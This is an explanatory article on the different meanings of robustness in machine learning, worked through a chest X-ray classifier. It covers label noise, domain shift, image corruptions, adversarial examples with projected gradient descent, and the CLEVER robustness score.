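# Why AI systems have no single kind of robustness, and how the setting decides which kind matters

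## What it means to call an AI system robust

In artificial intelligence, robustness is a system's ability to keep working when conditions change. The word is common in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn a task from examples, but researchers use it for quite different things. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) analysed 560 papers on the subject and concluded that the notion is "ill-defined". *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) checked the indexes of three of the field's most influential textbooks and found the word in none of them.

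Most of the confusion comes from the word "conditions". A program that reads chest X-rays can encounter several kinds of change, which have little in common except that each may cause the program to start making mistakes.

### A classifier and its data

A program of this sort is called a classifier because it sorts inputs into classes. Given an X-ray, it produces a score for each of several findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual construction. One part of a neural network turns the pixel brightnesses into a shorter list of numbers that summarises the image. Another part turns that list into a raw score for each finding, and a fixed function converts each raw score to a number between 0 and 1. Whoever runs the system then picks a threshold, say 0.5, and treats an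 X-ray as showing a finding if its score for that finding is above the threshold.

The network learns its own rules for turning pixels into a score from training data, a large set of X-rays each labeled with the supposedly correct answer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its scores fit the labels. Developers then measure its accuracy on test data, which they have kept out of training. For example, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 70 percent of the patients from two hospital systems for training, 10 percent for tuning settings, and 20 percent for testing. They divided the data by patient rather than by image so that the network could not score well by having seen the same patient's chest before. Deployment data are the X-rays the classifier receives once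 a hospital starts using it.

A good test result is a forecast of how the classifier will do in deployment. The forecast assumes that every X-ray, whether in training, testing or use, is drawn independently from the same distribution, which statisticians call i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed"). If that is true, performance on a large enough test set will be close to performance on the ward. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, think it is false in most cases, because a training set is finite and limited to what its makers could collect, while the real world keeps producing new kinds of input.

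Many of the results below use AUC (or AUROC), the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease than to a randomly chosen one without it. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

### Four ways for the classifier to fail

Some of the training labels were wrong. The large public collections of chest X-rays hold hundreds of thousands of images, too many for radiologists to label by hand, so their makers mostly used software to extract the labels from written reports. The software has trouble with negation. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a case in which the radiologist had written that there was nothing "to suggest pneumonia", and the software recorded pneumonia. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check 120 images from each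 of two collections, MIMIC-CXR from Boston and CheXpert from Stanford. The radiologists agreed with between 49 and 59 percent of the labels. These figures don't give an error rate for the whole collections, because the sample contained equal numbers of six classes, including the difficult ones, and the two radiologists disagreed with each other about a fifth of the images. Still, in 64 of the 70 CheXpert cases where at least one radiologist objected to the label, the original report supported the objection.

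Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) measured the harm from such errors, known as label noise, in *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*. They started with X-rays whose labels a specialist had confirmed with CT scans, and deliberately switched some of the training labels between "normal" and "abnormal". Switching 2 percent of them lowered the AUC by 0.097. On two public collections, switching as many as 16 percent made no significant difference, which Jang and colleagues take as a sign that those labels were already bad. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because they come from a single network design without repeated training runs, and the AUC fell slightly less at 32 percent than at 16.

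Wrong labels in the test data cause a different problem, because they distort the measurement itself. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2022) compares two classifiers in an experiment on photographs with 40 percent of the labels wrong. The first scored 46.5 percent and the second 45.9 percent. Against the correct labels, their order reversed, with the first at 65.8 percent and the second at 69.9 percent.

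**A new hospital uses a different scanner.** Rafferty and Rajan trained a standard network on X-rays from a research hospital in Maryland. It reached an AUC of 0.921 on new patients from the same hospital but only 0.516 on images from Stanford, where 0.5 is chance. Researchers call the difference between training data and deployment data a domain shift. The scanner is only part of that shift, because the patients, the image processing and the way people write reports also differ. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* comes closer to isolating the scanner's effect. In that study, a network could be transferred to other X-ray devices with the same type of response function (the rule by which a detector turns radiation into pixel values), though sometimes with a loss of performance, but not to devices with a different type.

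Zech and colleagues found one way a classifier can come to depend on the hospitals it was trained on. About 34 percent of their X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, against 1.2 percent of those from a hospital in Maryland. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at their lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data. A network can learn to do the same because the images contain clues to where they were taken, and Zech and colleagues' network identified the hospital almost without error. Their pneumonia classifier, trained on data from both hospitals, had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two and 0.815 on patients from Indiana. The Indiana figure is rough because the data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the drop is statistically significant.

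A medical image can blur because the patient moves or because processing loses detail. Such unintended changes are called common perturbations. *MedMNIST-C* (2024), a set of tests for medical image classifiers, includes blur among the typical defects of chest X-rays and applies it at five levels of severity. In *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture*, a study of wrist images, blur was one of the three distortions that reduced accuracy most. Results for graininess are more mixed. In *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation*, Jiu, Nijjer and colleagues (2025) simulated the speckle that appears when too few X-ray photons reach the detector. Most of their disease classifiers held up fairly well, but the AUC of the one that distinguished a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) from poorly inflated lung tissue (atelectasis)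 fell by 0.355. Their harshest setting, ten photons per pixel, is a stress test far from ordinary practice, where a realistic low-dose image has about a thousand.

**Someone alters an image on purpose.** Suppose a person wants the classifier to miss a pneumonia and can edit the image file before the classifier reads it. The attacker works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel lowers the pneumonia score, then changes it in that direction by too little for a radiologist to notice. Because the changes all lower the score, they can add up to a wrong answer over tens of thousands of pixels, whereas random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe a case from dermatology, in which noise invisible to people makes a classifier label moles as malignant tumours.

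### What the everyday definition leaves open

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) starts from the intuition most people have about robustness, that small changes in the input should cause only small changes in the output. This is a reasonable first idea, and it fits the blurred image and the altered one, where there is an original X-ray to compare with the changed version. It fits the other two failures badly, because wrong training labels don't change the X-ray being classified, and the X-rays from a new hospital are of new patients, not changed versions of earlier X-rays.

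Even where the definition fits, somebody has to decide what counts as small. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) states that the results of a robustness analysis depend strictly on how the analyst defines "small" and "perturbation". For images, researchers usually measure size with a norm, a rule that turns all the pixel changes into one number. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel. In an image of only four pixels, changing one pixel by 4 grey levels gives a size of 4 under both norms. Changing all four pixels by 2 levels also gives 4 under the ℓ2 norm, but only 2 under the ℓ∞ norm.

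The gap widens on a real image. Zech and colleagues shrank their X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 in all). Shifting every pixel by one grey level, which no one would see, has an ℓ2 size of 224. Shifting a 4-by-4 square of pixels by 56 levels each has the same ℓ2 size but is visible. A 4-by-4 square is also the smaller of the two patches that *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) describes blurring in otherwise clean X-rays. Such a blur alters very few pixels, but it could matter a good deal if the patch covered a small lesion.

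The meaning of robustness also depends on what changes and who or what changes it. Blur isn't chosen to cause errors, so a tester can try several strengths and report the average result, whereas an attacker looks for the one change that works. To make definite claims about attacks, researchers write down a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, wants and can change. For example, the attacker might have a full copy of the classifier, want it to miss pneumonia, and be able to alter each pixel by at most two grey levels. Each part can affect whether the classifier withstands the attack. *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023) distinguishes white-box attacks, which can exploit the inner workings of the model, from black-box and grey-box ones. A classifier that withstands an attacker who can only submit images and read the scores may still fail against one who has the full copy.

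The definition is just as vague about the output. Suppose a classifier has to choose between "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", and gives them raw scores of 2.1 and 1.6. The margin, which is the gap between the predicted class's score and a rival class's score, is 0.5. A little blur lowers the pneumonia score to 1.8 and raises the other to 1.7. The margin has shrunk to 0.1, but the answer is still pneumonia. A second change of the same size in both scores would flip it. Whether the classifier was robust to the original blur depends on whether the scores or only the answer had to stay the same. A hospital may instead care about accuracy over a whole year, or may need the X-ray for a different task, such as tracing the outline of the lungs. When Jiu and colleagues added severe electronic noise, networks that do this tracing failed almost completely, while disease classification was on the whole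 more resilient.

Finally, whether a system counts as robust depends on how much loss of performance is acceptable. In *Dual-domain adversarial learning and feature constraint for unsupervised anomaly detection*, a model trained on one collection of chest X-rays was tested on another, CheXpert. It was 2.7 percentage points less accurate than a version trained on CheXpert itself, which the paper describes as a favourable result. Jang and colleagues, who also discuss chest X-rays, write that in medicine even a 1 percent loss of accuracy is intolerable, and by that standard the model fails. Freiesleben and Grote would expect the acceptable loss to be much smaller for a system that supports clinical decisions than for one that filters out emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

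Researchers have responded to these gaps in four main ways. Some have proposed a single score to measure how robust any classifier is. Freiesleben and Grote offer a single definition meant to cover every kind of robustness, with blanks for what must stay stable and what may change. A more sceptical view is that robustness is just another name for accuracy on new data. Tamponi and colleagues hold that the kind of robustness that matters depends on the setting where a system works.

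## Four forms of robustness and what each one measures

Researchers mostly study the X-ray classifier's four failures as separate problems, with different formulas, tests and remedies. A hospital that asks for a "robust" classifier could therefore get a model that does well on any one of the four tests.

### Label noise

With two classes, two flip rates are enough to describe label noise. Suppose the software that reads radiologists' reports records 30 percent of pneumonia cases as normal and 10 percent of normal cases as pneumonia. With more classes, every ordered pair of classes has its own flip rate, and Patrini, Rozza and colleagues collect these rates in a noise transition matrix, T, in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016). The entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of true class i carries the label j, so each row adds up to 1.

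| True class | Labeled pneumonia | Labeled normal |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Normal | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In a matrix like this, every pneumonia is equally likely to get the wrong label. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, call this class-conditional noise. Symmetric noise is a special case in which every class has the same error rate δ and the errors spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes, so each wrong label has probability δ/(K − 1). Real errors tend to be instance-dependent, meaning that their probability depends on the image as well as its true class, because a faint pneumonia is easier to miss than an obvious one.

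To test a remedy, researchers usually take data with trusted labels, flip some of the training labels at a known rate, train a classifier, and measure its accuracy on correctly labeled test data. Wrong test labels would distort this measurement. If 20 percent of them are wrong, a perfect classifier appears to be 80 percent accurate. With two classes and random flips, a classifier whose true accuracy is 90 percent appears to be 74 percent accurate, because it agrees with the label when both are right (0.9 × 0.8) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.2). If the errors follow a pattern, a classifier that has learned the labeling software's systematic mistakes could score above 80 percent, higher than the perfect classifier.

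The classic remedy changes the loss, the number that training tries to make small. The loss on an example is high when the classifier gives the recorded label a low score. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, published in 2013, looked for a corrected loss whose average over the random flips equals the ordinary loss on the true label. Write L(P) and L(N) for the ordinary loss when the label is pneumonia or normal, and C(P) and C(N) for the corrected versions. With the flip rates above, the requirement is

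0.7 · C(P) + 0.3 · C(N) = L(P)

0.1 · C(P) + 0.9 · C(N) = L(N)

If a is the rate at which pneumonias become "normal" and b is the rate of the opposite error, the solution is

C(P) = [(1 − b) · L(P) − a · L(N)] / (1 − a − b)

C(N) = [(1 − a) · L(N) − b · L(P)] / (1 − a − b)

Suppose the ordinary loss on an X-ray is 0.2 for the label "pneumonia" and 1.6 for "normal", and the corrected losses are −0.5 and 1.83. If the patient has pneumonia, the label is correct 70 percent of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 1.83 = 0.2, the same as the ordinary loss for the correct label. Over enough examples, the classifier trains as if every label were correct.

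The correction needs a lot of data when many labels are wrong, because it divides by 1 − a − b. With both flip rates at 0.4, the divisor is 0.2, and the corrected loss can change five times as steeply as the original. This makes one term in Natarajan and colleagues' error bound for linear classifiers five times as large. That term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so offsetting the increase takes 25 times as many examples.

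Patrini and colleagues extend this method to any number of classes by multiplying the list of losses by the inverse of T. Their "forward" version changes the predictions instead. If the network gives pneumonia a probability of 0.8, the probability of a pneumonia *label* is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58, and training compares this with the recorded label. The forward version did better in their experiments. Both versions require T, which is usually unknown. One can estimate it from examples whose true class is beyond doubt, because the label probabilities a network predicts for such an example are a row of T. Patrini and colleagues found that this estimate was the bottleneck.

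Sometimes no correction is necessary. On one artificial data set, Natarajan and colleagues trained an ordinary support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. It scored 90.8 percent with clean labels and 88.5 percent after they flipped 40 percent of the labels in each class. Equal flip rates move every probability towards one half without moving any across it, so a true probability of 70 percent becomes 54 percent. Unequal rates do more harm. With the X-ray flip rates, an image with a 60 percent chance of pneumonia gets the label "pneumonia" only 46 percent of the time, so a classifier that fitted the labels perfectly would call it normal. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 corrects this error, and Natarajan and colleagues' other remedy has the same effect by weighting the two kinds of mistake differently.

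Large neural networks can also memorise individual wrong labels. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, compared ten remedies with plain training on seven medical data sets. On images of bowel tissue with 50 percent symmetric noise, plain training peaked at 93.8 percent accuracy and fell to 52.3 percent by the end of training. With 50 percent instance-dependent noise, it peaked at only 76.6 percent, so the same error rate did much more damage when the errors fell on confusable images.

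Many of the newer remedies use the fact that a network fits correct labels sooner than wrong ones. In Co-teaching, for instance, two networks train side by side, and each picks the examples with the smallest loss for the other to learn from. In the symmetric test above, this kept accuracy at 82.8 percent to the end of training. Co-teaching does badly when some classes are rare, because a correctly labeled example from a rare class also has a high loss early in training and so looks mislabeled. On skin images with 20 percent label noise, it threw out every correctly labeled example of two rare classes, and its accuracy on both was zero.

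Ma and colleagues trained models to choose among five findings in CheXpert, the Stanford X-ray collection. Software extracted the training labels, and radiologists provided the test labels. Plain training ended at 37.1 percent accuracy. Only two of the ten remedies beat it, at 40.5 and 38.0 percent, and the smaller gain is within the variation between runs. The two methods that estimate a transition matrix ended at 33.6 and 28.6 percent. These results weaken the hope that success on artificially flipped labels will carry over to a hospital.

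An alternative is to find the wrong labels and remove them. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, worked partly with CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs in ten classes, labelled by human annotators. It comes in versions with 9.0, 17.2 and 40.2 percent of the labels wrong. Once a network has memorised a wrong label, its loss on that example is low, so the loss can no longer be used to detect the error. Li and colleagues look instead at the gradient, the list of adjustments to the network's internal numbers that would make it fit the example better. Memorising makes these adjustments smaller but preserves their pattern. For a cat labelled "dog", the pattern resembles neither the usual dog pattern nor the usual cat pattern. If changing the label to "cat" makes the pattern match the usual cat pattern, the method flags the example.

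Retraining without the flagged examples raised test accuracy by an average of 11.5 percentage points across 22 settings. The method misses most errors between labels that are easy to confuse. On a version with 100 classes, it found 54 percent of the errors between unrelated classes but 28 percent of those between related ones. Errors between related classes are probably more common in radiology, because people rarely confuse unrelated conditions such as a collapsed lung and a broken wrist.

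Islam and colleagues designed their 2026 benchmark to model the causes of labeling confusion. They blur or otherwise degrade an input and have a pool of classifiers vote on its label, so a handwritten 4 whose open top has filled with speckle may be labeled a 9. Co-Teaching and DivideMix, another popular method, failed on some of these data in ways they did not when unreliable labelers made a similar number of errors. The noise rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how hard the data are to learn from.

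Statisticians were working on a related problem long before neural networks became common. In 1964 Peter Huber modeled a set of measurements as a mixture,

F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH

where Φ is the normal distribution (the bell curve), ε is the fraction of bad measurements, and H is an unknown distribution from which the bad ones come. Suppose nine instruments read 10 and someone mistypes the tenth reading as 1,000. The mean is 109 and the median is 10. Huber's estimator lies between these two approaches. It minimises the squared error for readings close to the estimate, as the mean does, but beyond a cutoff the penalty grows only in proportion to the distance. With a cutoff of 1, it gives about 10.1.

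Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, describes Huber's work as the start of a "stability theory of statistical procedures". Huber assumes that the analyst knows how much of the data is bad but not what the bad data look like, and he judges an estimator by its worst performance over a range of possible distributions H for the bad data. Natarajan and colleagues' transition-matrix correction instead assumes that the flip rates are known, and it gives the right answer on average.

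### Domain shift

Domain shifts differ in which part of the data's distribution changes. Let x stand for an image and y for the correct answer. Their joint probability can be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Under covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. The new hospital might have older patients, but an X-ray of a given appearance is as likely to mean pneumonia as before. Label shift changes P(y), the frequency of each disease, while pneumonias and healthy lungs look the same as before. Concept shift changes P(y | x) itself. For example, a hospital might adopt a stricter definition of pneumonia, which changes the right answer for the same image. A move to a new hospital can easily involve all of these at once. Shifts also happen over time in one place, and Ben Braiek and Khomh mention changes in a hospital's patients and the evolution of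 viruses. A classifier can also cause a shift if people change their behavior in response to its predictions.

Label shift alone can make most of a classifier's warnings wrong without changing its AUC. Suppose a classifier catches 90 percent of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of patients without pneumonia. If 34 percent of patients have pneumonia, as in Zech and colleagues' Mount Sinai data, 82 percent of its warnings would be correct. If 1.2 percent do, as in their Maryland data, about 10 percent would be correct.

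The usual test is to train on some places or periods and measure accuracy on others. WILDS, published in 2021, is the best-known collection of data sets for this. One of them, Camelyon17, contains tissue slides from several hospitals, and its test slides come from a hospital that is not in the training data. Others involve satellite images, wildlife cameras and molecules. Robey (2024) used several of these data sets in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. For Camelyon17 and the satellite images, Robey chose between models using validation data that WILDS supplies from a shifted distribution. A developer may not have such data before entering a new hospital.

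A single accuracy figure depends heavily on the mix of cases in the test data. Suppose a classifier is right for 95 percent of patients in group A and 60 percent in group B. If 90 percent of patients belong to group A, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5 percent. In a hospital where the groups are equally large, its overall accuracy is 77.5 percent, even though its accuracy on each group is the same.

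If developers know the new mix in advance, they can prepare for it with importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each training example by

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_train(x)

In the example, each patient in group A gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each patient in group B gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Among 1,000 training patients, the 100 from group B now have as much total influence as the 900 from group A. Applying the same weights to the original test results gives 77.5 percent, so a developer could have predicted the drop before moving the system. But weighting can't help with a group missing from the training data, since the formula would divide by zero. Weighting by x also doesn't correct concept shift, where the old answers are wrong for the new place.

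When the future mix is unknown, developers can aim for the worst group. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Worst-group training minimises

max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

In practice, the algorithm measures the loss on each group during training and repeatedly shifts weight to whichever group is doing worst. Suppose this produces a second classifier, with 88 percent accuracy on group A and 80 percent on group B. On the 90/10 mix it scores 87.2 percent, 4.3 points below the original classifier, and on the 50/50 mix it scores 84 percent, 6.5 points above it. Which classifier is more accurate depends on the hospital's patient mix, with the second ahead once group B exceeds about 26 percent of patients.

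The same idea applies to shifts that don't come in neat groups. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) defines a model's robust risk as its expected loss on the hardest distribution in a set it might encounter. The paper contrasts this with aiming for good performance on a "typical" new distribution, which is possible if one can estimate how likely each distribution is.

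In their linear model, the accuracy lost to such protection is easy to calculate. Suppose an outcome depends on a measurement with a true slope of 1, but a hidden factor in the training data raises both together, so a slope of 1.5 fits that data best. Suppose also that the noise in each quantity has a variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.5. If M is the largest mean squared shift in the measurement to guard against, the best slope is 1 + 0.5/(1 + M), which is 1.05 for M = 9. On data like the training data, the protected model has an expected squared error of 0.95, compared with 0.75 for the ordinary model. Under the worst allowed shift, the protected model's error is 0.98 and the ordinary model's is 3.0.

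This calculation requires knowing the true slope and the noise, which training data often leave undetermined. If all the training hospitals had similar scanners, for example, the data may fit several accounts of what a different scanner would do. Kostin and colleagues argue that this is one of the main reasons "invariance" methods, which look for relationships that hold in every training environment, often do no better than ordinary training. They propose taking the worst case a second time, over all the explanations that fit the training data. In tests on gene-expression data, existing robust methods fell further behind the best achievable result as more of the test data came from unseen environments, and the new approach generalised better. The proof that it is optimal covers only the linear model.

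### Common perturbations

To measure robustness to common perturbations, a tester damages clean test images and keeps their labels. If A(c) is the classifier's accuracy on test images with corruption c, and the list has m corruptions, the simplest measure is the average:

average corrupted accuracy = [A(c₁) + A(c₂) + … + A(cₘ)] / m

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, made this kind of test standard. It applies 15 corruptions, such as blur, snow and compression artifacts, to the test photographs of ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. Each corruption has five levels of severity. For each corruption, the tester adds up the classifier's error rates over the five levels and divides the sum by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012. The average of the 15 ratios is the mean corruption error, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's errors prevents the hardest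 corruptions from dominating the result. If the classifier's error rate is 40 percent on blur and 20 percent on brightness, and AlexNet's rates are 80 and 40 percent, both corruptions count as 50 percent.

Other scores measure the loss of accuracy instead of its level, and they can rank the same classifiers differently. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe one that divides accuracy on altered images by accuracy on clean ones. A classifier that drops from 90 to 72 percent gets 0.8, and one that drops from 60 to 54 percent gets 0.9. The second counts as more robust, but a hospital would be better off with the first, which is more accurate on both clean and blurred images.

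An average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose one classifier is 60 percent accurate under each of four corruptions, and another is 75 percent accurate under three of them and 15 percent accurate under motion blur. Both average 60 percent, but the second would be much worse for a clinic whose patients can't keep still.

The main remedy is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images with their original labels. But if a developer trains on the same corruptions used in the test, the result is little evidence of how the model handles others. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore intended their corruptions for testing only. Robey describes a variant in which another network learns from examples what a natural change looks like, then generates altered training images.

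Researchers still use lists of this kind. In 2026, Islam and colleagues drew theirs from established robustness benchmarks. It included noise, blur, weather, rotation and stretching for images, and missing and distorted values for tables of data. Somebody has to choose what goes on such a list, so it can leave changes out. A list of damaged still images would miss a case that Tocchetti and colleagues mention, where a system detects an object in one video frame but loses it in a nearby frame that looks almost the same.

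### Adversarial examples

The usual formula for an attack allows any change δ whose size, in a chosen norm, is at most ε. The set of allowed changes is known as a norm ball, and the quantity of interest is the highest loss within it:

max over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y)

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every allowed change. Robey uses the usual setting for CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Color values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker can change each one by up to eight levels.

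No one can try every change, so testers search for one that makes the model fail. The standard search is projected gradient descent. It starts from the image or a random point near it and moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss. It then moves any pixel that is more than eight levels from its original value back to that limit, a step called projection. It repeats these steps perhaps ten or a hundred times.

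The classifier has failed on an image if the search finds an error, but a better search might find errors that this one missed, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, to make results comparable. It ranks classifiers separately for ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ2 attacks and common corruptions. Two other approaches don't rely on a successful attack. A certificate proves that no allowed change alters a prediction, and the CLEVER score estimates how large a change would have to be to alter it.

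The contrast with common perturbations is clearest in a linear model. Suppose a model has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of +1 or −1. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results, and outputs "pneumonia" if the total is above zero. Suppose each input then changes by ε, up or down.

If a coin toss decides whether each input rises or falls by ε, most of the changes cancel. The total moves by a random amount whose standard deviation is ε times the square root of 10,000, which is 100ε. An attacker who knows the weights raises every input with a weight of −1 and lowers every input with a weight of +1. Each change then lowers the total by ε, so it falls by 10,000ε.

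Both changes are the same size under any of the usual norms (ε under ℓ∞ and 100ε under ℓ2). The attacker's advantage comes entirely from the choice of direction, and it grows with the square root of the number of inputs. For an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, the advantage would be a factor of 224.

Suppose the total for some X-ray is 500, with inputs measured in grey levels. Random changes of one level per input flip the answer only if their combined effect reaches five standard deviations, which happens less than once in a million tries. The attacker can flip it by changing each input by just over 0.05 levels. Storing images in whole levels, as files usually do, gives little protection, because the attacker can change 501 inputs by one level each instead.

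Independent coin tosses model sensor noise well but not fog or a change in exposure, because those move many pixels together. If 5,100 of the weights are +1 and 4,900 are −1, brightening every input by ε raises the total by 200ε, which is twice the typical random change but only a fiftieth of the change the attacker achieves.

The main remedy is adversarial training. For each batch of training images, the algorithm runs projected gradient descent to find harmful changes, then adjusts the network to give the right answers on the changed images. Formally, it minimises the highest loss in the norm ball around each training image, averaged over all the images. With ten steps per attack, training takes roughly ten times as much computation as usual.

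The linear model also suggests why this might lower accuracy. An attacker can move the total by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so training favors models with less total weight. A model that used only the 100 most informative pixels, with weights of ±1, would move by just 100ε under attack. But it would ignore the information in the other 9,900 pixels, and many weakly informative pixels can together support a good diagnosis. Robey reports this kind of trade-off in two neural networks on CIFAR-10, where more emphasis on robustness lowered accuracy on clean images and raised it under attack.

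The protection also depends on guessing the attack correctly. Kostin and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial training does only about as well as standard training when the changes in the test differ from those in training. A norm ball leaves out many changes that a real attacker could make. In an example from Ben Braiek and Khomh, someone puts on sunglasses to fool a face recognition system, which changes a modest number of pixels by a large and visible amount.

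There are also standards between the average and the worst case. Part of Robey's thesis concerns "probabilistically robust" learning, which trains a model to withstand most of the allowed changes instead of all of them. For the linear model with 10,000 inputs, withstanding 99 percent of the random changes requires a margin of about 233ε, while withstanding every change requires 10,000ε. The 99 percent standard would be sensible for a noisy detector, but an attacker would choose a change from the remaining 1 percent.

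The table sets out the usual practice for each form.

| Form | What changes | When | Who or what causes it | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | The training labels | Before training | Annotators or labeling software | Average accuracy on correctly labeled test data |
| Domain shift | The distribution of inputs, of answers, or of answers given inputs | Between training and use | A new place, time or population | Average accuracy in the new setting, or accuracy on the worst group |
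| Common perturbations | A single input | During use | Movement, weather, sensors or file compression | Average accuracy over a fixed list |
| Adversarial examples | A single input | During use | An attacker | The worst case within a stated limit |

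## One number for robustness: the CLEVER score and what it leaves out

When a search for adversarial examples fails, the classifier may be robust or the search may have been weak. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, objected that researchers were treating the results of particular attacks as properties of the network. This biases comparisons, because testing a network with the attack it trained on makes it look more robust than it is.

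Weng and colleagues wanted a "comprehensive and attack-agnostic robustness metric". They modeled it on BLEU, a score for machine-written text that doesn't depend on how the program produced the text. They also wanted the metric to run on large networks. Formal verification can find the smallest harmful change exactly, but in 2018 it could take hours for a single input to a network of a few hundred neurons. They proposed the CLEVER score (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), which estimates the smallest harmful change in a chosen norm.

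The argument for such a score is good. A successful attack shows only that the smallest harmful change is no larger than the one the attack used, but a hospital needs to know a size below which every change is safe.

### From a slope to a safe distance

Let g(x) be the margin of the predicted class over one rival on an X-ray x. The rival can't win while g is above zero. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of g, the steepest rate at which it can change per unit of distance. A change δ then lowers the margin by at most L times the size of δ:

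g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L · ‖δ‖

The right-hand side stays at or above zero as long as

‖δ‖ ≤ g(x) / L

So the margin divided by the steepest slope is a safe distance. With several rival classes, we calculate this distance for each and take the smallest.

The value of L depends on the norm used to measure the attacker's change. The gradient of g lists how fast the margin changes with each pixel. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can move every pixel by the full amount, so the effects add up, and the relevant steepness is the sum of the absolute values in the gradient (its ℓ1 norm). Under an ℓ2 limit, the most damaging change runs directly against the gradient, so the steepness is the gradient's ordinary length (its ℓ2 norm). In general, if the change is measured in the p norm, the gradient is measured in the dual norm q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Hölder's inequality guarantees that the margin can't fall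 faster than the gradient's q norm per unit of change.

Take a linear model with two inputs, weights of 3 and 4, and a margin of 1. The ℓ2 norm of the weights is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the safe ℓ2 distance is 1/5 = 0.2. Lowering the inputs by 0.12 and 0.16 moves them exactly this distance and reduces the margin by 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1, to zero. For ℓ∞ changes, the dual norm of the weights is 3 + 4 = 7, so the safe distance is 1/7, or about 0.143. Lowering both inputs by this amount also brings the margin to zero.

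A linear model has the same slope everywhere, but a neural network doesn't. Suppose the margin on some image is 1, and in the worst direction it falls with a slope of 2 for the first 0.3 units and a slope of 10 after that. The prediction flips at a distance of 0.34. Dividing the margin by the steepest slope gives 0.1, which is safe but overcautious. If one looked for the steepest slope only within 0.2 units of the image, one would find 2 and calculate a distance of 0.5, which is too large. The search covered only 0.2 units, so it can't support any claim beyond that. For this reason the bound has a cap at R, the radius of the ball in which L is the steepest slope:

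safe distance = min( g(x) / L , R )

Weng and colleagues proved that the bound also holds for networks with ReLU units, the most common kind of artificial neuron, whose output has a kink where the gradient doesn't exist.

### Estimating the steepest slope

The theorem requires the true L, which nobody can calculate for a large network. An ImageNet picture consists of 150,528 numbers, far too many for an exhaustive search of the ball around it. Weng and colleagues estimate L from samples instead:

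1. Pick 1,024 random points in the ball of radius R = 5 around the image, and calculate the gradient of the margin at each.
2. Measure each gradient in the dual norm and keep only the largest value.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima, and use its upper end point as the estimate of L.
5. Divide the margin by this estimate, and cap the result at R.

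The fourth step comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record values such as the highest flood in a century. One of its theorems states that the maxima of large batches, suitably rescaled, can settle into only three families of distributions, if they settle at all. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family because it has a finite upper limit, as the slopes in the ball must. Its formula is

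G(y) = exp( −[(a − y)/b]^c ) for y < a

where a is the end point, b sets the spread and c the shape. If the 500 maxima crowd together just below 5, for instance, the fitted end point might be 5.1, slightly steeper than anything in the sample. A standard test of fit found no significant departure from this shape for at least 93 percent of the images on every network.

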